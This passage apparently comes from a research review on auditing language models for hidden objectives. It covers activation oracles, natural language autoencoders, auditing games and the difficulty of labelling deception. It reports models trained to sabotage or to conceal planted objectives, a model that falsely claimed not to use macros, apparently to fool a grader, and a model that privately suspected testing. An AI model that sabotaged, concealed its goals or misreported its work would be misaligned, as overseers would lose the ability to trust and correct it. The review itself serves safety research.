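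Every model in these sets had something to find, so the results provide little evidence about false alarms. *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026) included two harmless models alongside three trained to sabotage Anthropic. A person working with an auditing agent identified all three saboteurs and flagged neither harmless model. The chance of getting all five right by coin toss is 1 in 32. But the saboteurs had not been trained to conceal what they were doing, so this was an easier test than the original game.

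### Descriptions of activations in words

Some white-box tools use one language model to describe another's activations. In *AuditBench*, for example, an activation oracle answered questions about a model's activations in ordinary sentences. Such answers are easy to read, but it is hard to tell what they are based on. The describing model might recover the input text from the activations and answer from its own knowledge, without revealing anything else about the model under study.

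Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, tested two earlier methods, LIT and Patchscopes. Both insert activations from one model into another, and LIT also trains the second model to answer questions about them. The test questions asked for facts related to the input text, such as the currency of a country it mentioned. The researchers compared both methods with an ordinary model that received the text and no activations:

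| Model | LIT | Patchscopes | Text only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.64 | 0.38 | 0.64 |
| Ministral-8B | 0.61 | 0.27 | 0.68 |

The text was enough to answer the questions, so a high score on them is not evidence that a method reveals anything beyond the text. Li and colleagues also trained a model to reconstruct the input text from Llama's activations. An ordinary model that read only the reconstructed text again averaged 0.64.

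They then trained a model on biographies of invented people, so that it learned facts the describing model had not. LIT got the people's countries right 72% of the time when the facts fitted stereotypes about their names, and 3% of the time when the researchers shuffled the facts among the people before training. Both methods scored zero on every question when the countries, foods and other details were also invented.

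These low scores are not conclusive, because a model can store a fact without representing it in the particular activations that researchers examine. In a more convincing reverse experiment, Li and colleagues trained the describing model on the invented facts and gave it activations from a model that had not been trained on them. LIT still gave the "right" favourite food 45% of the time, and that information can only have come from the describing model.

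The models in these experiments were small, but newer methods have the same problem. Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026) report in *Building Better Activation Oracles* that oracles still invent details and give vague answers, and that they are hard to evaluate because the input text may be recoverable.

### Explanations that can rebuild an activation

A natural language autoencoder (NLA) does not need questions with known answers. One language model describes an activation h in words, and another uses only the description to produce a reconstruction h′. Training rewards them for making the squared distance between the two,

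‖h − h′‖²,

as small as possible. A description therefore has to contain information about the activation, although the individual statements in it may still be false.

*Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) objects that a description's score does not depend on what the model would do if someone changed the activation. Adding a false claim to the description, such as that the model is estimating the reader's social class, changes the score only as far as the new wording changes the reconstruction.

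*On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) measured how well the score separates true descriptions from false ones. In 320 comparisons, the true description of an activation always scored better than descriptions of other activations. It scored better than fluent versions of itself with one, two or four false claims only 56–64% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. Substituting the description of a different activation increased the error by 23.86 degrees, while substituting a fluent false version increased it by only 0.06 degrees. The score is therefore good evidence that a description belongs to a particular activation, but weak evidence for any single claim in it.

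More training does not necessarily solve this. Chen (2026), in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, reports that as training continues, descriptions become more useful for predicting behaviour but also include more unsupported details. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the rate of false claims stayed roughly flat during training. Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, tested NLAs on auditing tasks, such as noticing that a model has made something up without saying so. Performance improved on every test early in training, but longer training sometimes made it worse.

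NLAs nevertheless did well in the game about reward models. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained an NLA and an SAE on general text that did not include the documents about the invented study. Agents with the NLA could identify the cause of the model's behaviour without searching its training data, while the SAE did not reliably help. A typical successful agent got the model to put chocolate in a recipe, then found NLA descriptions that linked the behaviour to known biases of reward models, some of which mentioned the Oxford study by name.

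This success does not fully answer the concern Li and colleagues raised. Both halves of the NLA began as copies of the audited model, so the describing half had already learned about the study. It might have detected that an activation was about chocolate and filled in the rest from its earlier training. An auditor would still find out something true about what the audited model had learned, but not whether the model was using it when it wrote the recipe. A control could start the NLA from a version of the model that had not yet been trained on the documents. This may be feasible, because Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that NLAs seem to transfer well between versions of a model.

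The researchers also tested some descriptions by intervening. In one experiment, a user asked Claude Opus 4.6 for an odd number, but the instructions contained a formula that rewarded even ones. The model almost always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. The researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the NLA's description, produced activations from the original and edited versions, and added the difference to the model's activations at one token. The model then gave odd numbers more often than when they added a random direction. This is better evidence that the description captured something the model used. However, the original behaviour was sensitive to small changes in the prompt and did not seem to occur through the public service.

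### Audits before release

Developers have also used these tools on models without planted objectives. Anthropic's 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6, a report that accompanies the model, lists activation oracles, SAE features and attribution graphs among the tools tried in the alignment assessment. Attribution graphs estimate how features affect a particular output. The auditors had no planted objective to check the results against, so they had to look for independent support.

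Early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian or another language. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report that NLA descriptions of the model's internals suggested it took the user to be a native speaker of that language, often well before it began to answer. This led the researchers to look for training examples in which someone had translated the question into English but left the answer in the original language, and they found such examples.

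In another case, researchers gave the model a sum to solve with a tool they had rigged to return 492 instead of the correct 491. The model reported 491 without mentioning the conflict. NLA descriptions suggested that it had already computed the answer itself, and an attribution graph supported this. The descriptions mentioned deception only at the point where the model gave its answer, so the researchers concluded that the model had noticed the discrepancy but had not planned to deceive.

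The motive was harder to confirm in an audit of Claude Mythos Preview. The model was told not to use macros, a kind of shortcut in code, but it used one anyway and added a line stating that it had not. The output shows that this statement was false, but the claim that the model meant it to mislead a grader comes from the NLA.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also used NLAs to look for signs that Opus 4.6 suspected it was being tested. They found such signs in more than 5% of conversations on 10 of 16 evaluations, and on seven of those ten the model never mentioned a suspicion in its output. The signs became more common when the researchers steered the model towards believing it was in a test, and tended to become less common when they made the prompts more realistic. These changes support the measurement without anyone needing to know what the model believed, but they don't show that the percentages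 are accurate.

### The difficulty of labelling deception

Testing a deception detector requires examples that people have correctly labelled as honest or deceptive. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, argue that researchers do not yet have the examples they need. The paper concerns strategic deception, in which a model tries to make someone believe something false to achieve an outcome. Whether an answer is strategically deceptive depends on the model's beliefs and goals as well as its words.

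For example, researchers can train a model to give wrong answers to anyone called Alice. The model might be trying to mislead Alice, or it might only have learned a response to her name. If a detector doesn't flag these answers, it may have missed a deception, or there may have been none to detect.

Role-play also makes it hard to tell whether a model is lying. One test tells a model that it is a Secret Service agent guarding a facility under the White House and must hide a security breach. Gemini 2.5 Pro gave a false assurance, but it also described its posture and tone of voice, as if it were writing fiction. In a different experiment, Smith and colleagues told Gemini that it was Qwen, another company's model. They found it very difficult to make Gemini drop this identity, so it may have come to believe that it was Qwen, in which case saying so would be honest, though false.

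A model's written reasoning sometimes includes an intention to deceive, which can settle whether the model is being deceptive in those cases. But a detector tested only on those cases might just recognise talk of deception, and could fail on a model that deceives without writing about it.

Smith and colleagues had hoped to avoid these problems by training a known belief into a model. They concluded that researchers cannot assume the training worked, because training on synthetic documents sometimes fails to implant a belief, especially an implausible one. Checking whether the model holds the belief requires the same tests researchers would use on any other model.

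### Grading by what the trainers planted

The same problem affects the auditing games. Their answer key records what the trainers tried to plant. Like the labelling rule of a synthetic dataset, this describes how the data was generated, and the model may have learned something else. After the training on reward models, for instance, it might aim for high scores, or it might have acquired 47 separate habits, including one of adding chocolate to recipes. In either case, it would behave the same way on the 47 biases it trained on.

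The grading can also reward an auditor for describing the training. In the version of the game that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues ran, an auditor won if its report established that the model knew of its biases as a documented phenomenon. One accepted way to establish this was to find the documents in the early training data. Agents that could search only that data often found them almost immediately by typing in "reward model". They had correctly identified what the trainers did, but the documents alone could not show what the model had learned to do with the information.

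An auditor can also be marked wrong for reporting something true about the model. Sheshadri and colleagues did not remove quirks that Llama already had, and they acknowledge that agents may find real problems that are not in the answer key.

Researchers can check a planted objective by observing behaviour. Sheshadri and colleagues tested each of their 56 models in 50 scenarios designed to bring out its planted behaviour, and every model showed that behaviour more strongly than the original Llama did. Many also produced confessions before they were trained against confessing, which suggests that they had some information about their own behaviour. For a behaviour such as flattering users, this is nearly all the confirmation needed, because the answer key does not specify a motive.

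A check for an objective has to include situations in which the alternatives would lead to different behaviour. One such test uses the five biases that were described in the model's training data but that it was never trained to show. We would expect these biases if the model's objective was to get high scores, but would have little reason to expect them if it had only learned 47 separate habits. The scenarios in *AuditBench* are less suited to this, because largely the same automated process generated both the scenarios and the conversations used to plant the behaviours. A model that had learned a slightly different rule could pass if both rules led to the same behaviour in situations of that kind.

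In one audit, a model gave only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic. Testing it only with Anthropic researchers would not have shown whether it favoured them or flattered anyone who works on AI. The agent that found the behaviour also posed as users from other AI companies, which made it clear that the model favoured Anthropic specifically.

Concealment makes such checks harder, since researchers can't simply ask a model about an objective it has learned to deny. Smith and colleagues suggest planting beliefs that affect more than a model's statements about them. For example, a model that believes the user is a woman may give different advice even if it refuses to state the user's gender. But they warn that role-play could also explain this behaviour. Role-play is hard to rule out in *AuditBench*, where Llama learned to play a fictitious model called PRISM-4 and received a reminder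 of that identity during every audit. Researchers could remove the reminder to test how far the behaviour depends on the role.

When behaviour can confirm a planted objective, the trainers know which situations to try but the auditors do not. Auditing games can therefore measure whether examining the model's internals helps auditors find the right situation. They cannot measure success on objectives that behaviour would not confirm even in that situation, because no one could be confident of the correct answer.
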